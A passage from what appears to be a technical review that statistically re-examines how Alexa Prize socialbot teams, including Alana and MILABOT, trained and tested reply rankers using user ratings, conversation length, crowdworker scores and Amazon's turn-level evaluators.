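Shalyminov and colleagues defend the method by assuming that most turns in a good conversation are good. Given enough conversations, they expect the best and worst replies to stand out, because the best will appear more often in good conversations and the worst in bad ones.

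This works when the errors are random. Suppose half of all conversations get the positive label, and a certain kind of reply raises the proportion to 55%. The average label for that reply then rises from 0 to +0.1. If the reply occurs in 1,000 conversations, the average has a standard error of about 0.03, so the effect is visible even though 45% of the labels are negative. If it occurs in only 50, the standard error is 0.14, and the effect can't be distinguished from noise.

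But more data doesn't help if a good reply tends to occur in bad conversations. The apology in the sixth row is an example, since the socialbot has no reason to apologise unless something has gone wrong. Suppose only 30% of conversations that have gone wrong still end with a high rating, and an apology raises this to 35%. The apology helps, yet its average label is −0.3. Ten times as many conversations would only make the ranker's estimate of −0.3 more precise.

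The context can correct some of this. If the ranker can detect from the last few utterances that the conversation has gone wrong, it can compare the apology with other replies made in the same situation, which would average −0.4. However, its input covers only the three previous turns, which leaves out earlier trouble and the user's general mood.

There is also some evidence against treating all turns equally. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that the average of annotators' judgements of single turns tracked outsiders' ratings of whole conversations reasonably well, but not users' own ratings. One explanation offered in the paper is that outsiders could reread the conversation, while users of a spoken system may have forgotten parts of it. Later turns also influenced the overall score more, so a ranker that spreads the score evenly gives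 early turns too much credit and later ones too little.

A conversation's overall rating can differ greatly from the ratings of its turns. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) includes a conversation rated 1.0 overall, though its turns averaged 3.7. Alana's method would have counted every one of those turns as a failure.

### The live test

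During the semifinals, the team compared the two rankers on real users. Alana averaged 3.26 over 191 conversations with the hand-weighted ranker and 3.28 over 272 with the linear ranker. Papaioannou and colleagues conclude that training on noisy, sparse user feedback can continuously improve the system.

The test can't support this. With a standard deviation of about 1.4 for single ratings, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

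1.4 × √(1/191 + 1/272) ≈ 0.13

The observed difference of 0.02 is less than a sixth of its standard error. Two identical versions of Alana would differ by at least 0.02 in nearly nine out of ten such tests. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −0.24 to +0.28, so the linear ranker might have been considerably better or considerably worse than the formula.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.1, the team would have needed about 3,000 rated conversations for each ranker. With 1,500, an observed gain of 0.1 would be just large enough to be statistically significant, but a true gain of 0.1 would look smaller than that in half of all tests. For a true gain of 0.02, the team would have needed about 77,000 conversations for each ranker. The team's test could reliably have detected only a gain of nearly 0.4 or more.

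And 0.1 would have been a good result for a new ranker, because Alana's fixed rules chose many of the replies before the ranker ran. The team tested larger changes the following year. In *Alana v2*, Cercas Curry, Papaioannou and colleagues report switching off two of Alana's bots, Persona and Eliza, for about a week at a time. With every bot running, Alana had averaged 3.56 over about 30,000 conversations. The average was 3.51 without Persona, 3.45 without Eliza and 3.41 without either, each over more than 5,000 conversations.

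Removing Eliza, which handled remarks that no other bot could answer, lowered the average by only 0.11. With this many conversations, that drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the 3.56 came from the end of the 2017 competition and the other figures from 2018, so something else may have changed in between.

Timing may also have affected the 2017 test. The team doesn't state whether it assigned users to the two rankers at random over the same days or ran one ranker after the other. Alana's ratings were changing by much more than 0.02 at the time. Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2017), in *Alana*, give an average of 3.12 for the whole semifinal period and 3.3 for its last week. They call the trained ranker effective, but they were also improving NewsBot during those weeks and found that following a story over several turns helped, so the rise in ratings can't be credited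 to the ranker.

The neural ranker has even less evidence from live users. Alana had its best day on 18 October 2017, with an average rating of 3.52, but the team appears never to have published a live comparison of the neural ranker with either of the others. The team judged the neural ranker better because it was more accurate on stored conversations.

### The test on stored conversations

In 2018, Shalyminov and colleagues compared the rankers on a much larger scale, using stored conversations. They built one training set labelled by rating and another by length, each with 500,000 instances, half positive and half negative. The rating set again left out conversations rated 3. The length set contained only replies from clearly long or clearly short conversations.

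For the test, the Alana team used praise from users, rather than ratings or conversation length, as the sign of a good reply. They used a sentiment detector and hand-picked phrases to search the logs for user turns such as "that's pretty cool" or "you're funny", and took the bot's preceding reply as the good one. They drew the bad reply at random from the whole dataset. This gave 24,982 cases with two replies each, so random guessing would give a P@1 of 0.5.

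| Ranker | P@1, trained on ratings | P@1, trained on length |
|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | 0.584 | 0.365 |
| Linear | 0.773 | 0.742 |
| Neural | 0.847 | 0.824 |
| Neural, with more data | not tested | 0.87 |

The hand-weighted ranker, which needs no training, scored 0.478. For comparison, the team rebuilt the dual encoder, a neural model from earlier research on task-oriented conversations.

The neural ranker was clearly the best at this test, but the test is easy. In an example from the slides, the user has just named Bob Dylan as a favourite singer. The good reply says that Dylan is a songwriter, singer, painter and writer, and the user responds "You're so smart!" The randomly drawn reply is about wanting to meet Will Smith. A ranker can pick the good reply just by matching the name Dylan.

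In a real conversation, all the candidate replies respond to the same remark. If the user says "Bob Dylan", one bot might describe him, another might offer a news story about his Nobel lecture, and a third might ask for the user's favourite song. The ranker has to predict which of these on-topic replies this user would enjoy most, and a ranker that scores 0.87 against random replies could still do no better than chance at that task.

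The test may not even show that the ranker can recognise a reply that fits the context. Besides fitting the context, the good replies all drew praise, which most of the random replies presumably did not. Jokes and fun facts probably attract more praise than requests to repeat something. A ranker that ignored the context and gave high scores to jokes and facts might therefore do quite well, especially as its inputs include the name of the bot. The team doesn't report the simple check of hiding the context from the ranker.

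Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon released two trained models with *Neural Response Ranker for Alana, Heriot-Watt University's Alexa Prize Socialbot*. They left out the bot names so that other teams could use the models, and warned that the models' accuracy might differ from the published figures. The competition's rules prevented them from releasing the conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

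The scores below 0.5 deserve more attention than they got, because with nearly 25,000 cases, chance would rarely move a random guesser's score more than 0.01 away from 0.5. The dual encoder trained on length preferred the random reply almost two times out of three, so it must have learned a real difference between the two kinds of reply and scored it the wrong way round. The hand-weighted ranker may have scored poorly because praise often follows jokes. A good answer to "tell me a joke" need not repeat any name or noun from the request, so the formula gives it a low score.

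Yet the hand-weighted ranker had done about as well as the linear one with real users. Their average ratings were 3.26 and 3.28, although the hand-weighted ranker's P@1 on stored conversations was much lower, at 0.478 against 0.773. The comparison is loose, because the team had retrained the linear ranker on far more data by 2018 and the live test was too small to rule out a real difference. Still, it is the only place where Alana's published results connect P@1 to user ratings, and it provides no evidence that a higher P@1 makes users happier.

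The team had already seen an early sign of this in 2017, when its first learned ranker, trained to tell real replies from random ones, performed badly in conversation. Shalyminov and colleagues planned to make the training task harder by finding bad replies that resembled the good ones. They note that the logs rarely contain both a good and a bad reply to exactly the same context.

One way around this is to pay people to judge the replies that the system didn't use. For *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a dozen evaluators held about 20,000 conversations with a bot and scored every candidate reply from −3 to 7. A negative score meant that the candidate ignored a question, didn't fit the context or repeated something. This produced about 1.5 million labelled candidates, of which the bot had selected only 150,000. The labels were still noisy and partly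 subjective, but unlike Alana's ratings, they can be used to compare candidates for the same turn.

### Length as a target

Shalyminov and colleagues' most practical claim is that a socialbot team can train a ranker without any ratings. Every conversation has a length, so training on length let the team use unrated conversations too, which roughly doubled the available data. With the same amount of data, ratings worked slightly better than length for both the linear and the neural ranker. But the team had nearly run out of suitable rated turns at 500,000 instances, whereas they could extend the length set to a million, and the neural ranker reached its score of 0.87 on that larger set.

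Ratings produced the better ranker when the amount of training data was equal, so the advantage of length was that more length data was available. The results therefore don't really support the conclusion that Cercas Curry and colleagues draw from them in their 2018 competition paper, that user ratings "aren't stable enough" to serve as a training objective.

Length was also arguably part of the team's goal, since Amazon had asked for conversations that lasted 20 minutes. But misunderstandings lengthen conversations too. If a user asks when Bob Dylan was born, one candidate reply might give the date and another might ask which Bob Dylan the user means. The second reply adds at least one exchange, so if such questions are common in the logs, a ranker trained on length could learn to favour them.

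The team removed conversations of fewer than three turns, as well as the longest 5%, the latter to exclude users who kept repeating themselves. Together these made up about 14% of the data. The team also removed quiz turns, which it did not regard as natural conversation. The upper length cut-off removes extreme cases, but conversations of ordinary length can still contain several avoidable exchanges.

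Using the conversation's total length as the target for every reply creates a further error. If a user talks happily for 40 turns and then leaves because of one terrible reply, that reply gets the same high target as the others. Replies that can only occur late, such as the third part of a news story, also look better than they are, because they appear only in conversations that have already lasted long enough to reach them. The number of turns remaining would have been a more sensible target, since it would give the lowest value to the reply that ended the conversation.

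Extending conversations might not have raised the ratings at all, since length and ratings were barely related among Alana's own conversations. Longer conversations contained more complaints as well as more praise, and the test on stored conversations counted only praise.

Alana did not use a trained ranker in the 2018 semifinals because, as Cercas Curry and colleagues explain, the existing ranker had not been trained on replies from the socialbot's several new bots. Alana instead used a fixed priority list to choose among the bots, and the team planned to retrain the ranker on new conversations. In the meantime, the team trained a classifier for one bot on labels for single replies, just under half of which it had assigned by hand. Alana's ratings averaged 3.4 in those semifinals, up from 3.12 the year before, but so much else had changed that the rise isn't evidence against the learned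 rankers either.

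## MILABOT: predicted ratings as a reward for a reply-selection policy

Another 2017 team, from the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) at the University of Montreal, built a rating predictor and used its predictions as a reward for training MILABOT's ranker. The team also trained rankers on real user ratings and on crowdworkers' scores for single replies, and compared them all on real users. The rankers trained on predicted ratings did no better than a simple rule. A ranker trained on crowdworkers' scores came first in the opening test but did not keep its lead in two later tests.

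### Twenty-two response models and one scorer

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the whole system. The team also wrote a competition paper, which Amazon lists as *The Octopus Approach to the Alexa Competition*. MILABOT had 22 response models. Alicebot filled in hand-written templates, Evibot passed questions to the Evi question-answering engine, and Initiatorbot asked opening questions such as "Do you have pets?" Others retrieved Reddit comments, readers' comments from the Washington Post or snippets of web search results.

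The candidate replies varied widely in quality. In one example, after the user named Star Wars as a favourite film, one response model returned the international dialling code for Antarctica and another returned "How was your day?" MILABOT selected Alicebot's question about what the user had liked about the robots.

Some replies, including Evi's answers to direct questions and Initiatorbot's response to a greeting, had priority and bypassed the ranker. As with Alana, user ratings therefore covered turns where the ranker didn't choose the reply.

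On the remaining turns, a neural network scored every candidate reply and MILABOT spoke the highest-scoring one. The network took in 1,458 numbers describing the conversation and the candidate, such as averaged word vectors, words shared with the user's remark, and which response model had proposed the reply. It had to finish within 150 milliseconds to avoid a noticeable delay, which ruled out large networks.

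The team treated the choice of replies as a sequence of decisions. If a user asks to talk about politics, a joke may please them for one turn and then leave the socialbot unable to continue. A short news story may please them less at first but lead to factual questions that the socialbot can answer. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, so MILABOT's ranker was its policy. Training aims to raise the return, which is the total of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

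return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current reply, r₂ the reward for the next one, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The team trained five policies with the same kind of network but different sources of reward. It compared them with a fixed rule that used Evibot's reply if there was one and Alicebot's otherwise.

### Crowdworkers' scores for single replies

The first policy was called Supervised AMT, after Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where the team hired crowdworkers. Each worker saw the end of a real conversation with four candidate replies, and scored each reply from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent). The team collected 199,678 scores and trained the network to predict them. Unlike Alana's logs, this dataset contains judgements of several replies to the same remark.

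Workers saw at most the last four utterances, so they couldn't tell when a socialbot had been giving the same kind of answer throughout the conversation. The team found that workers overrated generic replies, which are acceptable once but tedious when repeated, so it lowered many of these scores by hand. For example, it changed every 5 for Alicebot to a 4.

On held-out examples, the network's predictions correlated with the workers' scores at 0.40. The replies it picked had an average score of 2.63, compared with 2.25 for the fixed rule. But workers had rated about 46% of its picks poor or very poor, partly because the response models often produced no good replies.

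These are judgements of appropriateness by people who were not in the conversation. Serban and colleagues point out that nobody knew whether these judgements correlated with the ratings of Alexa users, which the team ultimately wanted to raise, so the team built a rating predictor.

### The learned reward

The team's rating predictor, which it called a reward model, was a linear regression trained on 3,255 rated conversations and tested on another 1,085. Because it had so little data, the team used only 23 inputs. The training target for each turn was the user's rating of the whole conversation, a shortcut Alana's team also took.

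| Inputs | Number | Differ between candidate replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised AMT's probabilities for the five crowdworker scores, and whether the reply has priority | 6 | yes |
| Whether the reply is generic, and its length | 3 | yes |
| Type, sentiment and length of the user's last remark, and whether it is generic or shows confusion | 11 | no |
| Number of turns so far | 3 | no |

The final reward model averaged the predictions of five such regressions, each trained on a different part of the training data.

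It was a weak predictor. Its mean squared error on the test conversations was 0.96, against 0.99 for always guessing the average rating, and its Spearman correlation with the real ratings was 0.19. Amazon's predictor, trained on far more conversations, had reached 0.35. (An error of 0.99 for the average guess implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.0, whereas the intervals from MILABOT's live tests imply about 1.5. Perhaps the team halved the squared errors, which is a common convention. Either way, the reduction in squared error is only 3%.)

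Serban and colleagues blamed the small dataset and the noise in the ratings. One misunderstanding at the end might ruin the rating of an otherwise excellent conversation, and a user's mood, age and expectations also affect the rating. They also suspected speech recognition errors, although the recogniser's confidence correlated with the rating at only 0.05 to 0.09. Leaving out unrated conversations also added bias, since they thought dissatisfied users were less likely to give a rating.

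Of the reward model's 23 inputs, 14 are the same for every candidate reply, so only the other nine can affect the ranking. Although the team fitted the model to user ratings, it ranks candidates by a reweighted version of the predicted crowdworker scores, with adjustments for length and generic wording. The correlation of 0.19 would be less of a problem if it came from differences between replies, but much of it may come from inputs that can't help rank them, such as signs that the user is confused.

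The team first used the reward model to train a policy called Supervised Learned Reward. They fine-tuned the Supervised AMT network to reproduce the reward model's predictions on several thousand recorded conversations. The policy then picked the candidate reply with the highest predicted rating.

This training could have made the ranking worse, because the network could reduce its error by assessing the situation more accurately, even if it ordered replies less accurately.

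### Learning from real ratings

Another policy, Off-policy REINFORCE, learned from the ratings themselves. REINFORCE is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises the probability of actions in proportion to the reward that followed them. "Off-policy" means that it learns from conversations conducted by a different policy, here an earlier version of MILABOT. The team had over 5,000 rated conversations from 30 June to 24 July 2017 (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*).

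The policy turns the candidates' scores into probabilities, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. For each recorded turn, training then changes the network's weights, θ, as follows:

change in θ ∝ c × r × ∇ log π(a | h)

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the reply that MILABOT spoke, and π(a | h) is the probability that the new policy gives to that reply. The last term is the direction in which to change the weights to make the reply more likely. The reward r determines how large the change is. The importance weight c corrects for the fact that the old policy chose the replies:

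c = π(a | h) ÷ π_old(a | h)

Suppose the old policy told a joke in 20% of cases like this one, and the new policy would do so in 60%. The records then contain too few jokes to represent the new policy, so each recorded joke counts three times. A reply that the old policy chose 40% of the time and the new one would choose 10% of the time gets a weight of one quarter.

Strictly, c should be the product of these ratios for every turn up to the current one, because earlier replies affect whether the conversation reaches this point. But the product can quickly become very large or very small. Over ten turns, a ratio of 2 on each turn gives a weight of 1,024, while a ratio of ½ gives about 0.001. One conversation could then count a million times as much as another. The team therefore used only the current turn's ratio, which makes training more stable but introduces a bias.

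The team also adjusted the reward for each reply. It was 0 if the user's next remark was negative, and otherwise the conversation's rating divided by its number of turns. In a ten-turn conversation rated 4, each reply would get 0.4 unless the user responded negatively.

Rewards are never negative, so even a conversation rated 1 makes its replies slightly more likely. A conversation of the same length rated 5 has five times the effect. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, replies from badly rated conversations tend to become less likely overall.

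The team started from the Supervised AMT network and adjusted only one layer of weights to avoid fitting the noise in a few thousand ratings. The resulting policy therefore still relied heavily on the crowdworkers' labels, and the responses it chose averaged 2.61 on the crowdworkers' scale, almost the same as Supervised AMT's 2.63.

### One rating or a value for every turn

Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward used the same algorithm, with the reward model's predictions in place of real ratings. A reply still got a reward of 0 if the user reacted negatively, and otherwise it got the predicted rating for that turn.

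The following invented conversation has four turns and no negative remarks. The predicted rewards are also invented.

| Reply | Reward if rated 2 | Reward if rated 5 | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the user has pets | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| Gives a fact about the user's rabbits | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.3 |
| Quotes an unrelated film | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.6 |
| Asks what the rabbits are called | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.0 |

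(The predicted rewards are larger because the team did not divide them by the number of turns. Only differences within a column matter here.)

With real ratings, the film quote gets as much credit as the fact about rabbits, and all four rewards depend on how generously the user rates. The predicted rewards differ between replies and don't depend on who the user is. They are less noisy, but they can be wrong in the same way every time.

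To see the trade-off, suppose that conversations containing a certain kind of reply have a true average rating of 3.2, and that single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. One rating is typically about 1.5 away from the true average. This random error is variance, and averaging more ratings reduces it. If the reward model always predicts 3.0 for this kind of reply, it is wrong by 0.2 however many conversations the team adds, and this constant error is bias. The prediction is typically more accurate than the average of the real ratings up to about 56 conversations, after which the average is more accurate.

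A small bias can still put replies in the wrong order. Suppose a second kind of reply has a true average rating of 3.1 and the reward model predicts exactly that. A ranker that follows the predictions will always prefer it to the first kind, although the first kind is better. With enough real ratings, the right order would eventually emerge (leaving aside the problem that some replies mostly occur in bad conversations). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, the team would need about 3,500 conversations for each kind of reply.

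Serban and colleagues describe all their policies in terms of bias and variance. Supervised AMT had low variance because it was trained on nearly 200,000 scores for single replies, but high bias because those scores didn't measure satisfaction with a whole conversation. Off-policy REINFORCE had low bias and high variance. The researchers expected the learned reward to fall in between, though it also had some variance because it was trained on a few thousand noisy ratings.

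### Q-learning in a simulated conversation

The team trained its fifth policy, Q-learning AMT, in simulated conversations. A realistic simulation would need to generate what a user would say next, which is about as hard as building a socialbot, so the team predicted only three properties of the user's next remark: its type (one of ten, such as a question, a greeting or a rejection), its sentiment (negative, neutral or positive), and whether it was generic. Together these give 60 possible states.

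A simulated conversation works as follows:

1. The simulator picks at random a recorded conversation whose latest remark matches the current state.
2. The policy chooses one of the candidate replies.
3. The policy receives a reward between −2 and 2, equal to the crowdworker score that Supervised AMT expects for that reply.
4. Three small neural networks predict the next state from the conversation and the reply, and the process repeats from step 1.

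The networks learned from about 500,000 recorded exchanges, but they predicted the next state only slightly better than a baseline that used each state's overall frequency. Their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that remain, was 19.5, compared with 23.9 for the baseline.

Q-learning trains the network to estimate the return for each candidate reply. After each simulated turn, it moves the estimate for the chosen reply towards

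reward + γ × (highest estimate among the next turn's candidates).

A reply can therefore get credit for leading to a situation where good replies are available. However, the team tried only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for γ. Even at 0.5, a reward three turns later counts for only an eighth as much as an immediate one, so distant rewards can't have had much influence on the policy.

The states also contain no topic information, so after a reply about films, the simulation might continue with a remark about politics from someone else's conversation. The policy could learn that a certain kind of reply tends to provoke a complaint, but it could learn little about how to develop a subject over several turns.

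User ratings played no part in the reward. It came entirely from the crowdworkers' scores, as predicted by Supervised AMT.

### Checks before the live tests

Before trying the policies on users, the team used two methods to estimate how well each would perform. They reused the recorded conversations and their ratings, with importance weights to correct for the different choices each policy would have made. They also ran 500 simulated conversations per policy.

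| Policy | Estimated user rating | Simulated reward per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | not estimated | −0.29 |
| Supervised AMT | 2.06 | −0.15 |
| Supervised Learned Reward | 0.94 | −0.73 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE | 2.45 | −0.16 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | 1.29 | −0.28 |
| Q-learning AMT | 2.08 | −0.15 |

The estimated ratings were far too low, and one was below 1, the lowest rating a user could give. The shortened importance weights and the zero rewards after negative remarks made the estimates unreliable. Serban and colleagues acknowledge that off-policy REINFORCE also had an unfair advantage, because they had trained it to maximise the same estimate.

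The simulation favoured Supervised AMT, whose predictions supplied the reward. Even so, Supervised Learned Reward did surprisingly poorly. It was trained to pick the reply with the highest predicted rating, but by the crowdworkers' standard it did only slightly better than choosing replies at random, which scored −0.87, and much worse than the fixed rule. Fitting the reward model may have damaged the network's ability to order replies. Or users and crowdworkers may have wanted different things, in which case the policy should have done well with users.

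In a later paper on the same experiments, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *The Bottleneck Simulator*, take the poor result as a sign that the reward model didn't work well. (That paper renames several of the policies, and its description suggests that the reward model in question learned from crowdworkers' scores. The results are identical to those for Supervised Learned Reward in the 2017 paper, which states that the model predicted user ratings.)

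### Three live tests

The team ran three A/B tests with Alexa users in the summer of 2017. It assigned each user to a policy at random and ran all the policies in a test at the same time, so that each got a similar mix of users. It excluded conversations without a rating and discarded ratings from returning users, because their earlier experience might have influenced how they rated.

The table gives average user ratings with 95% confidence intervals.

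| Policy | Source of reward | Test 1: 29 July to 6 August | Test 2: 6 to 15 August | Test 3: 15 to 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | none | 2.86 ± 0.22 | | |
| Supervised AMT | crowdworkers | 2.80 ± 0.21 | | |
| Supervised Learned Reward | predicted ratings | 2.74 ± 0.21 | | |
| Off-policy REINFORCE | user ratings | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | predicted ratings | 2.84 ± 0.23 | | |
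| Q-learning AMT | crowdworkers, in simulation | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |
| Rated conversations per policy | | about 200 | about 600 | about 300 |

(The team's papers disagree about some of the totals. The numbers in the last row fit the widths of the intervals and add up to the roughly 3,000 ratings reported in *The Bottleneck Simulator*.)

Neither policy that used predicted ratings beat its counterpart without them. Supervised Learned Reward averaged 0.06 less than Supervised AMT, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.36 to +0.24. Replacing real ratings with predicted ones in Off-policy REINFORCE changed the average by −0.02, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.29. The test was too small to rule out a useful gain or a considerable loss, but it gives no evidence that the learned reward helped. It does seem to rule out a loss as large as the earlier checks suggested,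 since Supervised Learned Reward looked close to random in the simulation but had an average rating only 0.12 below that of the fixed rule.

Supervised AMT shows a similar gap between crowdworkers' judgements and users' ratings. Its replies scored 0.38 higher than the fixed rule's on the crowdworkers' scale, but its users' ratings were 0.06 lower. The interval for the difference in user ratings runs from −0.36 to +0.24, so a gain of 0.38 in user ratings is unlikely.

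Q-learning AMT won the first test. Serban and colleagues report that it was significantly better than every other policy, but they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. Based on the published intervals, if Q-learning AMT and the fixed rule were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, would occur about 6% of the time. The team also singled out Q-learning AMT after seeing the results for all six policies. With two-tailed tests and a standard correction for five comparisons, only its lead over Supervised Learned Reward remains significant.

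In the second test, which had three times as many users per policy, Off-policy REINFORCE scored 0.14 higher than Q-learning AMT. In the third, Q-learning AMT scored 0.03 higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Averaged over all three tests, with more weight on the more precise ones, Q-learning AMT scored 0.01 lower than Off-policy REINFORCE (95% interval for the difference −0.14 to +0.11). The policy trained on crowdworkers' scores and the one trained on user ratings were therefore about equally good on average.

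Q-learning AMT averaged about 3.00 over all three tests. The short paper's abstract highlights MILABOT's performance in live tests, and its introduction compares the policy's score of 3.15 with the semifinal average of 2.92 for all teams. That 3.15 was the best of six results in one test. In the second and largest test, the policy averaged 2.92, the same as the semifinal average.

### Risky and cautious replies

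Serban and colleagues attribute the first result to how much risk the policies took. Off-policy REINFORCE strongly favored Alicebot, whose replies were mostly safe and generic. Q-learning AMT more often chose comments from the Washington Post, search results and interesting facts, which could engage the user or derail the conversation. In the first test, Q-learning AMT's replies contained an average of 1.98 noun phrases, against 1.45 for Off-policy REINFORCE and 1.05 for the fixed rule. The team suggests that the simulation let Q-learning AMT try risky replies and learn how to recover when they failed.

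Q-learning AMT often chose a fact where Supervised AMT would have chosen a generic reply. The team interpreted this as a possible recovery strategy, but the evidence for that is thin. The team didn't check whether these facts tended to follow failed replies or whether they helped the conversation recover.

The team suggests that a change in users caused the reversal in the second test. American children were going back to school, so more of the users were probably adults, who might have less patience with a risky reply that went wrong. Many users had also tried other socialbots by then and might have expected more. If these changes caused the reversal, Off-policy REINFORCE should have kept its advantage in the third test, when the school year was under way, but the advantage disappeared. The team offers several possible explanations for this, including that users had grown tired of cautious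 replies and that the earlier tests had been too small to distinguish the two policies.

Chance could explain much of the pattern, though perhaps not all of it. The three gaps between the policies differ by more than chance alone would usually produce (p ≈ 0.04), so users or conditions may have changed. The team had also modified Initiatorbot and the profanity filter before the second test. Human transcribers checked the ratings in the first two tests, while the third relied on Amazon's speech recogniser.

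These changes affected both policies within a test equally, so they don't undermine the comparison between them, but they make it unsafe to compare averages from different tests. Serban and colleagues warn against this, yet conclude that both policies were substantially better than all the others, four of which ran only in the first test. In that test, Off-policy REINFORCE and the fixed rule both averaged 2.86.

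Off-policy REINFORCE had the longest conversations in the first test, at 37.5 utterances against 30.3 for Q-learning AMT, and the team took this as a sign of engagement. But the intervals were wide (± 7.2 and ± 4.6), and by the third test Q-learning AMT had the longer conversations. The team also noticed slightly more negative remarks in the first test's longer conversations, and thought some users might have been repeating themselves in frustration.

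MILABOT's opening questions may have mattered as much as its ranker. Initiatorbot picked these questions at random from a list of 40. Under the two leading policies, conversations in which it asked about animals, food or films averaged a rating of 3.17, while those in which it asked about news or politics averaged 2.91. The difference of 0.26 is nearly as large as Q-learning AMT's lead over the fixed rule in the first test. The team grouped the questions after seeing the results and gives no confidence intervals, so the true difference may be smaller. Serban and colleagues had expected the topic to matter but were surprised by which topics did well, since MILABOT had several response models for news and politics. They think the most likely reason is that many of its users were children or teenagers.

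## Amazon's turn-level evaluators in the CoBot toolkit

For the 2018 round, Amazon trained models to judge single replies and included them in the CoBot toolkit it gave to teams. These turn-level evaluators predicted how annotators would answer yes-or-no questions about a reply, such as whether it was on topic. They did not predict user ratings; Amazon had a separate model for that.

The evaluators gave the teams feedback on single turns, which user ratings did not provide. But the evaluators' labels, like the crowdworkers' scores that the MILABOT team used, came from annotators who had not taken part in the conversation, so a reply that pleased them might not have pleased the user.

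### Five questions about each reply

The training data came from about 15,000 Alexa Prize conversations with about 160,000 turns. For each reply, annotators answered "yes" or "no" to five questions:

- **Comprehensible:** does the reply make sense as a response to what the user said?
- **On topic:** is it about the same subject as the user's remark, or relevant to it?
- **Incorrect:** is it irrelevant or inappropriate?
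- **Interesting:** does it contain information that is both new and relevant, such as an extra detail about the baseball player the user asked about?
- **Natural to continue:** does it leave an obvious way to carry on, for example by asking a question about the current subject?

Amazon asked annotators whether a reply was incorrect, rather than whether it was correct, because an open-ended remark has no single correct answer and they can spot a wrong reply more easily than confirm a right one.

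*Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (Yi, Goel and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the models but omits the question about incorrect replies. The researchers treat the answers on comprehensibility and topic as a proxy for coherence, and those on interest and continuation as a proxy for engagement. They found that simple yes-or-no questions produced labels much faster than asking annotators about coherence and engagement directly.

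Annotators read each conversation from the beginning and judged a reply without seeing what came after it, so their labels don't reflect how the user reacted. Unlike Fang's rating predictor, which relied heavily on users' reactions, the evaluators need only the conversation so far and a candidate reply, so a socialbot can run them before it responds.

### From text to four scores

Yi and colleagues built their version of the evaluators as a single neural network with four outputs. It scores a reply as follows:

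1. A sentence encoder turns each utterance into a list of 600 numbers that represents its meaning. The team compared three encoders and chose a one-layer Transformer, which was fast and did best overall on three standard language tasks.
2. A recurrent network (an LSTM with 256 units) reads the encoded utterances from the past five turns, both the user's and the socialbot's, and condenses them into one summary of the context.
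3. The network combines this summary with a set of hand-designed features.
4. Three fully connected layers of 256 units each turn the combined list into a yes-or-no prediction for each question, with a probability attached.

The hand-designed features include the topic of the turn, the lengths of the remark and the reply, how similar the two are in meaning, and whether they mention the same names. Others describe the dialogue act, or function, of an utterance, such as asking for an opinion or giving information. The last group comes from an entity grid, a table of the people and things mentioned in each turn, which helps the network detect changes of subject.

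Training one network on all four questions worked better than training four separate ones. The team suspects this is because the questions are closely related.

Without the hand-designed features, the evaluator for "interesting" did no better than chance. Adding them increased the other three evaluators' scores on the coefficient described below by a factor of about two to three.

### Accuracy and the balance of answers

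The evaluators' accuracy looks high for most questions, but for some of them annotators gave one answer far more often than the other. They called only 16% of replies interesting, for example, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right 84% of the time. The table compares each evaluator with a model that always gives the more common answer. The figures for "incorrect" come from Khatri and colleagues, and both papers report the rest.

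| Question | Share of "yes" labels | Accuracy from always giving the more common answer | Evaluator's accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | 80% | 80% | 84% | 0.37 |
| On topic | 45% | 55% | 64% | 0.29 |
| Interesting | 16% | 84% | 83% | 0.12 |
| Natural to continue | 71% | 71% | 75% | 0.32 |
| Incorrect | 44% | 56% | 93% | 0.83 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient in the last column gives no credit for simply guessing the more common answer. It uses the numbers of true positives (TP, where both the evaluator and the annotator chose "yes"), true negatives (TN, where both chose "no"), false positives (FP, where only the evaluator chose "yes") and false negatives (FN, where only the annotator did):

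MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

This equals the Pearson correlation between predictions and labels when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect evaluator gets 1, one that guesses at random gets about 0, and one that is always wrong gets −1. By convention, an evaluator that always gives the same answer also gets 0.

The result for "interesting" is easier to picture with counts. Neither paper publishes them, but the accuracy and the coefficient together imply roughly the following for every 1,000 replies:

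| | Annotator: interesting | Annotator: not interesting |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: interesting | 15 | 25 |
| Evaluator: not interesting | 145 | 815 |

The evaluator labeled 40 replies as interesting, and annotators agreed on 15 of them (38%). That is more than twice the rate at which annotators found replies interesting overall, but the evaluator missed 145 of the 160 replies they found interesting.

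These figures don't show how useful the evaluator would be in a ranker, because a ranker can use the evaluator's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. If the evaluator gives one candidate reply a 40% chance of being interesting and another 5%, it predicts "no" for both, but the ranker can still rank the first higher. Neither paper reports how well the probabilities ordered candidate replies to the same remark.

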